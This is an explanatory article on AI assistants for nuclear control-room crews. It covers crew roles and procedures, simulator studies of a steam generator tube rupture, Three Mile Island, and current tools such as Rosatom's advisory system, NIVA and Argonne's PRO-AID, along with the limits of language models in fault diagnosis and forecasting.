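# AI assistants for nuclear control-room operators: design, simulator testing and over-reliance

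## What do control-room operators do, and where could an assistant help?

An operator assistant is software that gives the control-room crew of a nuclear power plant information, forecasts or advice about the plant. The crew consists of the licensed operators and their supervisor, who run the reactor during a shift. Some assistants look for faults in pumps, valves and sensors. Others predict how temperatures and pressures will change, help operators work through written procedures, or answer typed and spoken questions. The term covers simple calculations and displays as well as artificial intelligence.

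Plants have installed some assistants in working control rooms, while others are research prototypes that have run only on simulators. Office tools that search plant documents use some of the same technology, but they do not advise a crew during a shift. Bad advice in the control room can change what happens to the reactor, so it is more serious than a bad document search that wastes some of an engineer's time.

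### The crew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and their operators. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors, two unit operators typically work the main control panels of each reactor. One, the operator at the controls, watches the panels and makes routine adjustments to power, level and pressure. This operator cannot leave the area around the reactor controls until another operator takes over, and plants typically mark that area with a barrier or coloured carpet. The other, the balance-of-plant operator, runs equipment tests and takes on other work that would distract the operator at the controls.

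A unit supervisor directs both of them. The unit supervisor reports to a shift manager, who is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant and declares an emergency if there is one. A shift technical advisor, who knows reactor physics and thermodynamics, gives the crew an independent assessment when something goes wrong. Non-licensed operators work outside the control room, where they take readings and operate equipment.

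The two unit operators hold a reactor operator's licence. The unit supervisor and shift manager hold a senior licence, which under US federal regulations (eCFR) lets them manipulate the controls and direct other licensed operators. The technical advisor needs no licence, though many plants give the job to someone who has one. A single operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators per shift, and at least one senior operator must always be in the control room. To stay in practice, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and take an annual examination.

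Crews do much of their work aloud. *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors* (Boring, 2023) describes the routine in existing American plants, most of which still have paper procedures and analog panels. The supervisor reads out a step, the operator repeats it, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has understood. Other plants divide the work differently. At one plant whose crews took part in a large simulator study, described below, the reactor operator reads the emergency procedures, an assisting operator carries out most of the actions, and the supervisor stands back to keep an overview. These differences complicate the design of an assistant, because a message on the supervisor's screen would reach the person reading the procedure in one plant and the person keeping an overview in another.

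### Written procedures

Normal operating procedures cover planned work such as starting up, shutting down and changing power. Each alarm has a response procedure, which lists the value that triggers the alarm, the likely causes and the actions to take. Abnormal procedures cover faults such as a small leak, which the crew may be able to handle with the reactor still running. Emergency procedures apply when the reactor has shut down automatically or emergency cooling has started, or when either should happen.

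When an unexpected alarm sounds, the operator follows a fixed routine of silencing it, reporting it to the unit supervisor, checking that no other alarm has arrived at the same moment, acknowledging it and then working through the response procedure. The procedure includes checking a redundant instrument to see whether the alarm is genuine. After a reactor shutdown, so many alarms can arrive that the crew can't follow this routine. According to the NRC manual, the crew then suspends it and picks out the alarms that point to failing safety equipment or worsening conditions. An alarm flood like this is a clear case of high workload, the term researchers use for the mental demand that a task places on an operator. Sorting alarms by cause and importance is one obvious job for an assistant.

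Crews may do simple, frequent tasks from memory. For tasks that are complex, rare or have serious consequences if done wrong, they must have the procedure in hand, and they circle each step before reading it and strike it through after finishing it. Written procedures help because an operator may never meet a given accident outside training, the order of the steps often matters, and a colleague can check each action against the written step. An industry analysis cited in the manual attributed three of every four significant events between 1995 and 1999 to human error.

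The rule has exceptions. An operator can shut the reactor down by hand, without asking permission, whenever reactor safety is in jeopardy. In an emergency, a senior operator may depart from the plant's licence conditions if no action they allow would adequately protect the public.

### From first alarm to action: a ruptured steam generator tube

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows at high pressure through thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. Water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive reactor water leaks into the steam side, from which it can escape to the atmosphere. The crew has to find the damaged steam generator, seal it off, and lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops.

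In *International HRA Empirical Study*, Bye, Lois and colleagues (2011) recorded 14 licensed crews dealing with this accident at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. (HRA stands for human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a safety task.) The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a control room driven by a real-time model of the whole plant. Their own control room had panels and alarm tiles, while the simulator had screens, so the researchers gave each crew about eight hours of preparation.

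The accident begins with a radiation alarm on the steam side and an abnormal water level in one steam generator. After about three minutes, the large overview screen also shows falling pressure and level in the pressurizer (the tank that controls reactor pressure), extra water flowing in to replace the loss, and a slight imbalance in the feedwater. None of these signs is dramatic, and someone has to call up a separate screen to see the detailed radiation readings. An assistant could combine the signs, identify a tube leak as the likely cause, and estimate how long the crew has before the reactor shuts down automatically.

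The crew must then choose a procedure. One crew judged the leak small enough for an abnormal procedure that keeps the reactor running. The crew shut the reactor down and switched to the emergency procedure only when the leak grew. Bye and colleagues accepted this as correct, but it delayed the crew by three or four minutes. A running estimate of the leak rate, shown beside the abnormal procedure's limit, would be directly relevant to that choice.

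The emergency procedure, known as E-0, starts with checks that the safety systems have come on. After eight to ten minutes the crew reaches step 19, a check for radiation on the steam side. If the reading is high, they switch to E-3, the procedure for a tube rupture. At a later step, they also switch to E-3 if the water level in any steam generator is rising uncontrollably. An assistant that can read plant data could watch for both conditions from the start and report as soon as either one is met. It is less clear whether the crew should then skip ahead, since the steps in between confirm that emergency equipment is working.

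Under E-3, the crew isolates the damaged steam generator by closing its steam outlets and stopping its feedwater. The control actions take less than three minutes, but the crews needed 16 minutes on average from the rupture. They spent most of that time noticing, checking, reading and deciding, and advice could plausibly help them do this faster.

The crew then cools the reactor by releasing steam, usually from the intact steam generators. E-3 specifies the maximum rate, but four of the 14 crews triggered an automatic protection system this way, and three of those lost time working out what had happened. An assistant could help by forecasting whether the current cooling rate and pressure difference will cause the steam lines to shut. Next, the crew lowers the reactor pressure. This step happens quickly, and the crew has to watch several stopping conditions at once. Three crews stopped too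 early or for the wrong reason. Software can monitor several limits continuously. Finally, the crew stops the emergency injection of water. All 14 crews managed this, so an assistant has little to add.

The same crews also faced a harder version, in which a steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube and the remaining radiation signals on the steam side failed.

| Task | Time allowed | Average, tube rupture only | Average, harder version | Crews failing, of 14 (rupture only; harder) |
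| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | 20 min (25 in the harder version) | 16:10 | 26:54 | 1; 7 |
| Cool the reactor | 15 min | 8:32 | 6:40 | 1; 0 |
| Lower the reactor pressure | 15 min | 7:21 | 5:50 | 1; 2 |

"Failing" here means missing a time limit based on how quickly trainers expect a crew to act. Every crew eventually isolated the right steam generator, the slowest after 45 minutes. The faster cooling in the harder version is partly an artefact of the scenario, because the broken pipe left only one way to cool, which removed the chance of tripping the protection system.

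The delay in isolation is the more informative result. With no radiation signal, step 19 gave the crews no reason to move to E-3. Most moved to it through their own reasoning, mainly from the rising water level in one steam generator. Crews therefore still have to diagnose faults when they have written procedures. The case for diagnostic help is strongest when the expected signal is missing, but an assistant would also have to work without that signal.

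The crews then faced one more fault. They opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer to lower the pressure, and when they closed it, it stayed slightly open. For seven crews the display correctly showed the valve as open, and all seven shut the backup valve within three minutes. For the other seven the display showed it as closed. None of those crews shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed, and three never did. Bye and colleagues point out that the clearer signs of a leak appeared only after the five minutes were up, so the test was severe. Still, a single false indication caused the gap between the two groups. An assistant that compared the valve signal with the temperature and level in the tank that collects the discharge might have caught the leak. If it had relied on the valve signal alone, it would have repeated the error and perhaps made the crew surer that the valve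 was closed.

### Three Mile Island

A relief valve of this kind stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a fault in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped the feedwater pumps, the reactor shut down automatically, and the relief valve opened to limit the pressure. The valve should then have closed, and the control-room instruments indicated that it had, but cooling water was pouring out through it. The light on the panel showed only that the electric power used to open the valve was off.

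The crew had no instrument for the water level in the reactor vessel. They relied on the pressurizer level, which was high, and concluded that the core had enough water. Fearing that the pressurizer would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. Later they also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated and partly melted. The valve had been open for more than two hours before anyone shut the backup valve behind it. The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable effect on health.

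Each of these actions would have made sense if the reactor had been full of water. The crew lacked situation awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of the plant's present state, what it means and what will happen next. (The NRC manual uses nearly the same phrase for a short look around before starting a job.) More data alone would probably not have given them this understanding. About a hundred alarms sounded within minutes, and the pipe below the valve was far hotter than it should have been, but the crew attributed the heat to a harmless cause. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that equipment failures started the accident and that deficient training had left the staff unprepared for it.

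The changes that followed shaped the control room an assistant now has to fit into. Plants reviewed their panel designs and based training on a systematic analysis of the operator's job. They also rewrote emergency procedures around symptoms, so a crew can respond to a falling level or a rising pressure before it knows the cause. The post of shift technical advisor dates from this period, and in July 1983 the NRC published its rule on the minimum number of licensed operators per shift.

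The NRC's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982) clarified the requirements for a safety parameter display system, which gathers a minimum set of variables critical to safety in one display. The NRC's reason, given elsewhere, was that operators must process large amounts of data when something goes wrong. Such a display is an operator assistant, although it contains no artificial intelligence.

### Rules, machine learning and language models

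Later assistants do more than display data, and they use three techniques. In rule-based software, engineers write the conditions themselves. For example, they might write a rule that high radiation on the steam side and a rising level in one steam generator together mean a tube rupture. Anyone can trace why the software gave its answer. But it covers only what the engineers foresaw, and this rule would not have triggered in the harder Halden scenario.

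Machine learning replaces handwritten rules with a statistical model that engineers fit to examples, such as years of sensor records or thousands of simulated accidents. The model may detect a combination of small deviations that nobody thought to write a rule for. But real accidents are rare, so most examples of them have to come from simulation. The model's answers can be poor where the plant behaves differently from the examples. Boring expects machine learning to help future operators anticipate the state of the plant and act early, though he calls his list of expected changes speculative.

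A large language model (LLM) is trained on text, answers in ordinary language and can call other software. An operator could ask it, in their own words, which procedure covers a leaking relief valve. Its training data doesn't include the reactor's current pressure, so it has to get that figure from the plant's data system. It can also produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Designers can combine the techniques. In the Halden case, a trained model might detect that the discharge tank was warming, a written rule might check the limit in the procedure, and a language model might summarize the finding in a sentence for the supervisor.

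## Which AI assistants do nuclear plants use today?

Most American nuclear plants now use AI to search documents and prepare paperwork. But Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has put an advisory system into control rooms. It calls the system artificial intelligence, although it is unclear how much machine learning the software contains.

### The control loop

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), by the Halden study's lead author, proposes a way to sort these tools. It starts from the control loop, meaning all the functions, human and automatic, that directly change the state of the plant in real time. The crew is part of the loop because operators open valves and start pumps, but an engineer planning next month's pump repair is outside it. Bye classifies a tool by who uses it and whether its output can affect the plant in real time.

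| Type of software | Who uses it | Effect on the plant in real time | Bye's examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic controller | Nobody directly | Direct | A machine-learning agent controlling the level of a tank in the chemical industry |
| Safety system | Nobody directly | Direct | Emergency shutdown, where he thinks the field isn't ready for AI |
| Control-room advice | The crew | Through the crew's actions | Filtering alarms, diagnosing faults, guiding procedures |
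| Autonomous control | The crew, who may be able to interrupt it | Direct | Possibly reactors in satellites or at remote sites |
| Maintenance support | System engineers | None directly | Checking sensor signals and calibration |
| Review of past events | Engineers and other experts | None directly | Searching and grouping event reports |

An engineer has time to check a suggestion before anyone acts on it, while a crew may have only minutes. Bye notes that tools outside the loop face less regulation, so plants can adopt new methods for them sooner. The Halden researchers were already using an early form of machine learning to check instruments in the 1990s. Tools outside the loop can still affect safety, since a maintenance mistake may leave a hidden fault that appears only when the crew needs the equipment.

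Bye's main condition for using machine learning inside the loop is that it be confined. If a program has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its one job, and separate safety systems can limit the harm if it fails. A language model that answers any question is much harder to confine. Bye adds that an AI engineer may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is rough because he doesn't say whether he means per use or per hour. It also applies most directly to software that acts by itself. Advice could be useful with a higher error rate if the crew actually checks it against the instruments.

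### Rosatom's system in the control room

Rosatom's Operator Information Support System gives control-room advice in Bye's sense. It has entered trial operation at Unit 6 of the Novovoronezh plant in Russia, a VVER-1200 pressurised water reactor. According to Rosatom's press release *Novovoronezh NPP Launched AI-Based Unique Digital Operator Assistant*, the software warns the crew of possible deviations and forecasts how an event will develop over the next 30 minutes. Rosatom says it covers 360 process systems and has 20 functions and about 200 interactive procedures. Novovoronezh has been the pilot site since 2014, so the project long predates the current interest in language models.

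In a second release, Rosatom says that it has also launched the system at Kursk II, a new Russian plant, and integrated it into the instrumentation and control system of Rooppur 1 in Bangladesh. Rooppur 1 is the first site outside Russia to get the system, and engineers were still commissioning the reactor when the release came out. Rosatom plans to put the system in all its modern units.

A 30-minute forecast would be long enough to be useful, since it exceeds the average time the Halden crews needed to isolate the damaged steam generator, even in the harder version. But its accuracy depends on what the crew does in the meantime. If the software assumes nobody acts, the forecast will be wrong as soon as an operator closes a valve. If it assumes the crew follows the procedure, the forecast may hide the effect of a missed step. Rosatom doesn't explain which assumption the software makes or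 how the display shows it.

It is also hard to tell what kind of software this is. The release introduces the system as an information support system "or, as they say today, artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a new label than a new technique. Maksim Tuchkov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for the project, calls it an exact digital copy of the unit that runs on actual plant data in real time. That description fits a conventional simulation, in which equations for heat, flow and pressure start from the current readings and run faster than the plant. Interactive procedures don't need machine learning either, because engineers can write the steps and conditions by hand. Rosatom says the pilot collected a large amount of data, which could have been used to train a model, but doesn't say that it was.

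The answer would affect how a regulator or a crew should test the system. A simulation goes wrong when its starting point is false or when its equations leave out the fault that has occurred. A digital copy given the false valve signal from Halden could have forecast the behaviour of a plant without a leak. A trained model can also go wrong in conditions that its examples didn't cover. Neither kind of digital copy is exact, because the software has to infer anything that the plant doesn't measure.

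Rosatom claims that the system significantly reduces the information load on operators and improves safety. It says operators previously had to analyse data from more than 12,000 sensors themselves, using long technical documents. This probably overstates the old burden, because alarms and summary displays already sort some of this data. The releases do not report forecast errors, false-alarm rates or results from crews working with and without the software, and they offer no independent evidence. They show that Rosatom considers the system ready for working control rooms, but not whether crews perform better with it.

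### American control rooms

American control rooms have safety parameter displays, added after the Three Mile Island accident, but the AI assistants proposed for these rooms are research projects. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues from Old Dominion University and Idaho National Laboratory discuss a chat interface that operators could use to ask about the plant's current status instead of collecting the information by hand.

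Another such project, Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID, monitors equipment and diagnoses faults in real time. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* describes it as using generative AI for the monitoring. But according to the press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID finds the fault using facility data and physics-based models, and a language model only explains it to the operators. As with Rosatom's system, it is hard to tell from the term "AI assistant" which part of the software does the technical work.

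In a more ambitious project, Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia are working towards a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (2026). The demonstration falls under autonomous control in Bye's table and was still a plan in February 2026. The US Department of Energy wants AI to help cut operating costs by more than half.

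Officials and journalists have described the human role in such plans differently. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covered a department scientist's talk at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium under a headline about AI replacing humans in power plants. According to POWER, the department's programme refers to AI workflows with a human in the loop. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where even the worst accident would do little harm, such as at a remote underground site or on the moon. He expects ordinary industrial plants to keep needing human oversight.

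### NIVA and other document tools

Most of the AI that American plants have adopted is outside the control loop. On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to the whole North American fleet. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) worked with the company. They chose the company through a competitive process, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

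NIVA has two working parts. A Knowledge Assistant answers questions in plain language from NRC guides, INPO standards, EPRI reports and similar documents. An Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, so an engineer searching for sticking valves might also find a report that describes the problem in different words. The user can ask follow-up questions about the results.

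Both parts rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches for passages relevant to the question and a language model then writes an answer from them. For the search, NIVA uses Atomic Canyon's own FERMI models. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that the company trained them on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. The answers cite the original records so that an engineer can check them, although the model may still have misread a passage or missed a more relevant one.

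Staff at several companies tried the assistants for six months before the launch. In March, Austin (2026) presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* and warned that all the screenshots showed unverified output. Atomic Canyon says that users have started to see benefits, but its announcement includes no error rates or measured time savings.

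Individual companies also have their own tools. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced the installation of Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon in California. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* describes it as a way to cut document searches from hours to seconds. Neutron can connect to a station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, whereas NIVA covers industry-wide knowledge. Southern Nuclear has built agents on Microsoft's Copilot that give information to maintenance planners, engineers and technicians, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*.

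### What "most plants use AI" means

In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year and that most had accepted, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The same article states, however, that the language models in NIVA and in the products of a competitor, Nuclearn, report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

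The confusion comes partly from the word "operations", which can mean running the reactor or running the company that owns it. Atomic Canyon describes NIVA's launch as a move into "scaled operational use", and Axios writes that the tool helps "plant operators" navigate documents. Neither phrase means that a licensed operator consults NIVA while controlling the reactor. Jerrold Vincent, a cofounder of Nuclearn, compares his company's products to ChatGPT for nuclear. They help staff file paperwork with the government and look up how a plant solved a similar problem before.

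The adoption figures also measure different things. NIVA became available at launch to plants that belong to the three industry organisations, but that doesn't show how many people use it or how often. Nuclearn claims more than 65 American partners, including a developer of small reactors as well as existing plants. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) reports that Nuclearn is also working with GSE Solutions to add AI to training simulators. None of these figures shows how many control rooms have crews that get advice from AI.

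Most of the claims come from companies with something to sell, and some investors have an interest in both AI and nuclear power. Nvidia, the partner in the autonomous reactor project, has also invested in Atomic Canyon. In a critical report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI laboratories investing in nuclear companies to power their data centres creates conflicts of interest that could weaken safety culture at the plants. These interests are a reason to want independent test results, though they don't show that the document tools work badly.

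### When an office tool enters the control loop

A document tool can become part of the control loop even if it isn't connected to plant equipment. Bye sees little regulatory concern when engineers use language models to search old event reports. If a plant uses the same tool to give the crew advice during a shift, he thinks it should meet the requirements for an advisory system inside the loop. The same applies to a remote centre whose experts can change the process while the plant is running.

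A document assistant can influence a reactor within minutes, even with no connection to the plant's equipment. For example, if a relief valve sticks, the shift technical advisor might type a question about it into the assistant and pass the answer to the supervisor, who acts on it. The assistant may also have no access to plant data, which could make its advice worse because its only information about the event would be what the advisor typed.

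NIVA's third part, a troubleshooting assistant, could come closer to this boundary. EPRI is leading the work, and Austin describes the assistant as producing plans for degraded components or system conditions. His schedule placed it in the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. An engineer could use it outside the loop to plan a repair over several days, but a crew with a failing pump might want the same plan immediately. Both could use the same software, so a plant that wants to keep it an office tool will need rules about who may consult it and when.

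## How does an assistant detect and explain a fault?

An assistant for the crew has to detect a problem using instruments that are never exactly right, whereas a troubleshooting assistant like the one EPRI is developing starts from a problem that somebody has already noticed. The usual method of detection is to predict what each instrument should show in a healthy plant, then look for readings that disagree with the prediction.

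### Residuals, and an example with three flow meters

The software predicts each measurement using a model of the plant, either a set of physical equations or a statistical model fitted to records of normal running. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get a difference called a residual. Because instruments are noisy, a residual is almost never exactly zero, so the software ignores any below a threshold that reflects the usual noise. It then compares the pattern of large and small residuals with the pattern that each possible fault would produce.

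In an invented example, three flow meters sit one after another on a pipe full of water. They read 500, 480 and 500 kilograms per second, and the random error of each has a standard deviation of 5. In this very simple model, the pipe has no branches, so the same flow must pass all three meters and any one reading can be used to predict the other two.

| Meters compared | Residual | If the middle meter reads 20 too low | If 20 leaks out between meters 1 and 2 | If 20 leaks out between meters 2 and 3 |
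| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minus 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 minus 2 | +20 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 minus 1 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The residuals match a faulty middle meter. Water that leaks out doesn't come back, so a leak before the middle meter would have lowered the third reading as well.

This conclusion depends on having all three meters. A reading of 480 from the middle meter alone could mean that the flow had dropped. With only the first two meters, the software could detect a disagreement, but either meter could be wrong or the pipe could be leaking between them. Even three meters can't distinguish every fault. Readings of 500, 480 and 480 could equally well come from a leak after the first meter or from a first meter that reads 20 too high. Telling these apart would take other evidence, such as a rising water level in a drain.

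A single set of readings wouldn't reliably show a fault either, because the errors of two meters combine. The difference between two healthy meters has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, so a gap of 20 is 2.8 standard deviations. A threshold of three standard deviations would miss it, while a threshold of two would catch it but also trigger by chance about once in every 22 checks, or nearly three times a minute if the software checks every second. It is better to average ten readings. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.2 and a gap of 20 is far too large to be chance, though this delays detection by ten seconds.

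### PRO-AID

Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID applies this method to whole systems of pumps, valves and heat exchangers. The software dates back to the 1990s, according to Menser's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024), although Argonne has since rewritten it. The user supplies the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how the equipment and sensors connect. Argonne says the software then builds a model of the system from a library of standard components.

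The model's equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Each equation links the readings of several sensors, and the difference between its two sides is called a residual. Where the plant has no instrument, PRO-AID calculates the missing value from the readings around it. The developers call this a virtual sensor. Richard Vilim, who leads the work at Argonne, told Menser that this almost doubles the number of variables available. But a virtual sensor gives a wrong value if one of the real sensors it depends on is wrong.

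Dave, Nguyen and Vilim connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tested the combination on a liquid-sodium purification loop at Argonne (*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, 2024). The facility's operators added a false 10 °C to one thermocouple's reading at the outlet of a heat exchanger. Five residuals crossed their thresholds about a minute later, a delay caused by the statistical test that stops noise from triggering an alarm.

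All five residuals used the faulty thermocouple and the same flow meter. PRO-AID could still tell which instrument had failed because each fault in its model disturbs a different set of residuals, and a bad flow meter would have disturbed at least one more. The residuals that stayed near zero were therefore as useful for identifying the fault as the five that didn't, like the agreement between the first and third meters in the example above.

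A program called the symbolic engine sits between PRO-AID and GPT-4. It stores the links between residuals, sensors, components and faults, and selects which of these facts go into GPT-4's prompt, partly because this version of the model could take in only about 12 pages of text. The operator can ask for the diagnosis, put a question in their own words, or request an analysis of one sensor. When the researchers asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 answered correctly that each would have produced a different set of residuals. Its list of rejected faults left out F6, which was the diagnosis, but it also left out F5, and the paper doesn't explain why.

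The symbolic engine controls what goes into the language model's prompt, but Dave and colleagues describe no program that checks the model's output. Their paper therefore supports a weaker claim than Argonne's press release, which, as quoted by Enlit World, says that the engine constrains what the model can output and "acts to eliminate hallucinations".

In the sensor analysis, GPT-4 interprets data as well as explaining PRO-AID's result. For the faulty thermocouple, it cited a rising average, a rising standard deviation and a less even spread of frequencies as signs of a possible fault. For a healthy thermocouple nearby, it reported changes in the same three directions but classified the sensor as normal. Both verdicts were right, and the changes in the faulty sensor were more sudden. Still, an operator who read only the second explanation might wonder why GPT-4 hadn't flagged a fault.

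Restricting the input seems to help. In a test on a modular process plant, *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) gave a small OpenAI model only the fault, the equipment and the required action, and a qualitative review found no invented equipment or failure modes. Jin and Bang (2026), in *Operator Assistance Framework for Heat Pipe Cooled Microreactor using Domain-Specific Language Model*, also separate diagnosis from explanation. Separate trained models classify the reactor's state, and GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model, turns the result into advice. Jin and Bang had only 253 sample dialogues for training and validation. The dialogue they present covers a normal startup that needed no corrective action, so it doesn't test how well the model explains a fault.

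Argonne National Laboratory now describes a version of PRO-AID, developed since 2024, that ranks possible faults by probability. If it diagnoses a failed sensor, it stops using that sensor and recalculates the virtual sensors. A second AI model reads the plant diagram and writes the input file, which saves work but adds another possible source of error.

The developers have also applied PRO-AID to data from working plants. At Monticello, an American boiling water reactor, residuals pointed to a fault in one of the feedwater pumps. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025), the plant's owner confirmed that a flow straightener in that pump had failed. This is better evidence than the sodium test because nobody had introduced the fault deliberately. PRO-AID identified the faulty pump but not the broken part, and one success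 can't show how often it misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

Most of this work now serves maintenance staff. Argonne says the explanations suit system and maintenance engineers. *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, by Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, presents automated diagnosis as a way to reduce operating and maintenance costs. Licensed operators have used PRO-AID on a simulator. Vilim said in 2024 that the next step was to load the crew's interface onto a plant computer, and that the main hurdle was convincing regulators that it wouldn't distract operators.

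### When the language model reads the plant data

Other designs give the language model more of the technical work. Texas A&M's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes researcher Zavier Ndum's AROMA-GPT as an LLM agent for supervising and controlling advanced reactors. This is an aim rather than a test result, and controlling a reactor goes beyond advising its operators.

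*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig that Ndum helped to build at the same university. The rig has three connected fluid loops, a mock control rod, and electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. When an operator types a question, software adds the current readings and a digital twin's forecast, with a label for each number. GPT-4o then writes the answer. Its instructions include temperature limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters.

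In one exchange, printed in full, the rig was idle and the user wanted 1.89 kilowatts of electric power. GPT-4o quoted the numbers correctly, compared the forecast with the limits and advised moving the control rod gradually. But it also said that the rig was not generating the required power and that the heaters were not operating at the required level. Those readings were normal for an idle rig. GPT-4o had treated a forecast of conditions after the power increase as the rig's expected current state. A control-room crew could mistake such an answer for a fault report.

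Lim and colleagues credit GPT-4o with recommending steps of 5% with 30-second pauses, and a hold at a rod position of 80%, but the printed answer contains neither. They also report that the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but don't say how many such readings they tested.

The prompt also left out the digital twin's forecast of electric output, which was 1,096 watts, 42% below the 1,889 watts the user had asked for. GPT-4o concluded that the rig could safely meet the demand. This may well have been true, since the researchers attribute the shortfall to an error in the twin, but the user could not tell from the answer that the forecast contradicted it.

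The prompt also contained only one set of current readings, so GPT-4o couldn't determine whether a temperature was rising or falling. Longer records create a different problem. In *S2S-FDD*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that training on text leaves language models poorly prepared for many streams of sensor data. Their software first converts the signals into written summaries of trends, cycles and deviations, which are closer to the model's training data. However, the model can't reason about details that the summaries omit.

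*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) measured more carefully how well language models diagnose faults directly, using a simulated underwater vehicle. It shifted the vehicle's centre of gravity and asked several models for the three most likely causes. GPT-5.5 included the true cause in 85% to 90% of trials, depending on the prompt, but ranked it first in only 43% to 75%. The best locally run model ranked it first in 20% to 30%. A nuclear plant has different faults and far more instruments, so these rates don't apply to one. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the local models would still matter to a plant that didn't want to send live reactor data to an outside company.

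Some fault detection doesn't need a language model. In *Using Generative AI to implement the discrepancy checker*, Athe, Dinh and Lin (2024) tried to use GPT to warn operators when a reactor moved outside the conditions an advisory system was trained on. One check was whether a sodium temperature lay between 380 and 389 °C. After extra training on the rules, GPT-3.5 gave the same alarm whatever the value and usually got the limits wrong. Current models are much better, but ordinary code can compare a number with two limits correctly every time.

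Ordinary code also leaves a record of the comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) argues that any AI facing the plant must provide auditable links from source documents through internal computations to its output. PRO-AID's equations can provide much of this. A language model's written reasons may not describe the computation that produced its answer, even if they sound like such a record.

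### Forecasting what happens next

Once the software has a model of the plant, it can also run it forward to predict what the plant will do next. Detailed physics codes are usually too slow for this. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) notes that advice during an accident needs much faster predictions. Researchers therefore train surrogate models to imitate simulation results or the behaviour of a test facility.

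The Texas A&M rig used a small neural network to predict the next ten seconds from the last 30 seconds of readings. The network's typical temperature error was 1.42 °C. Using the network, the digital twin simulated almost six minutes in 0.57 seconds, fast enough for an operator to compare several options. The average temperature error in that longer forecast was 3.15 °C.

Errors tend to grow the further ahead a model forecasts, because it feeds its own predictions back in as if they were measurements. *Predicting and forecasting reactivity and flux using long short-term memory models* (2025) found this in a simulated reactor, where forecasts were also better for changes that the training data covered well. A model that predicts ten seconds at a time must repeat the process 180 times to reach the half hour that Rosatom advertises.

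Language models can also forecast numbers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Framework to Predict Nuclear Power Plant Operating Parameters* (2026) describes NPP-GPT, a pretrained language model that researchers in Hefei, China, adapted to predict plant readings. The developers' institute, Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2026), says that NPP-GPT beat several mainstream methods on data from six operating conditions and coped well with noise and missing readings.

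A harder test is a plant that behaves differently from the training data. Lim, Lee and Bang (2026), in *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, trained a forecasting model on data from an experimental loop during normal running, power reductions and a simulated loss of electric power. They tested it on two unfamiliar transients, one with a new path for removing heat. With the model frozen, the forecast error exceeded a warning limit in 56.8% of cases. When language-model agents could recommend updates, subject to fixed acceptance rules, this fell to 35.8%. Updating clearly helped, but the results don't establish that the agents did better than fixed rules alone, because the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

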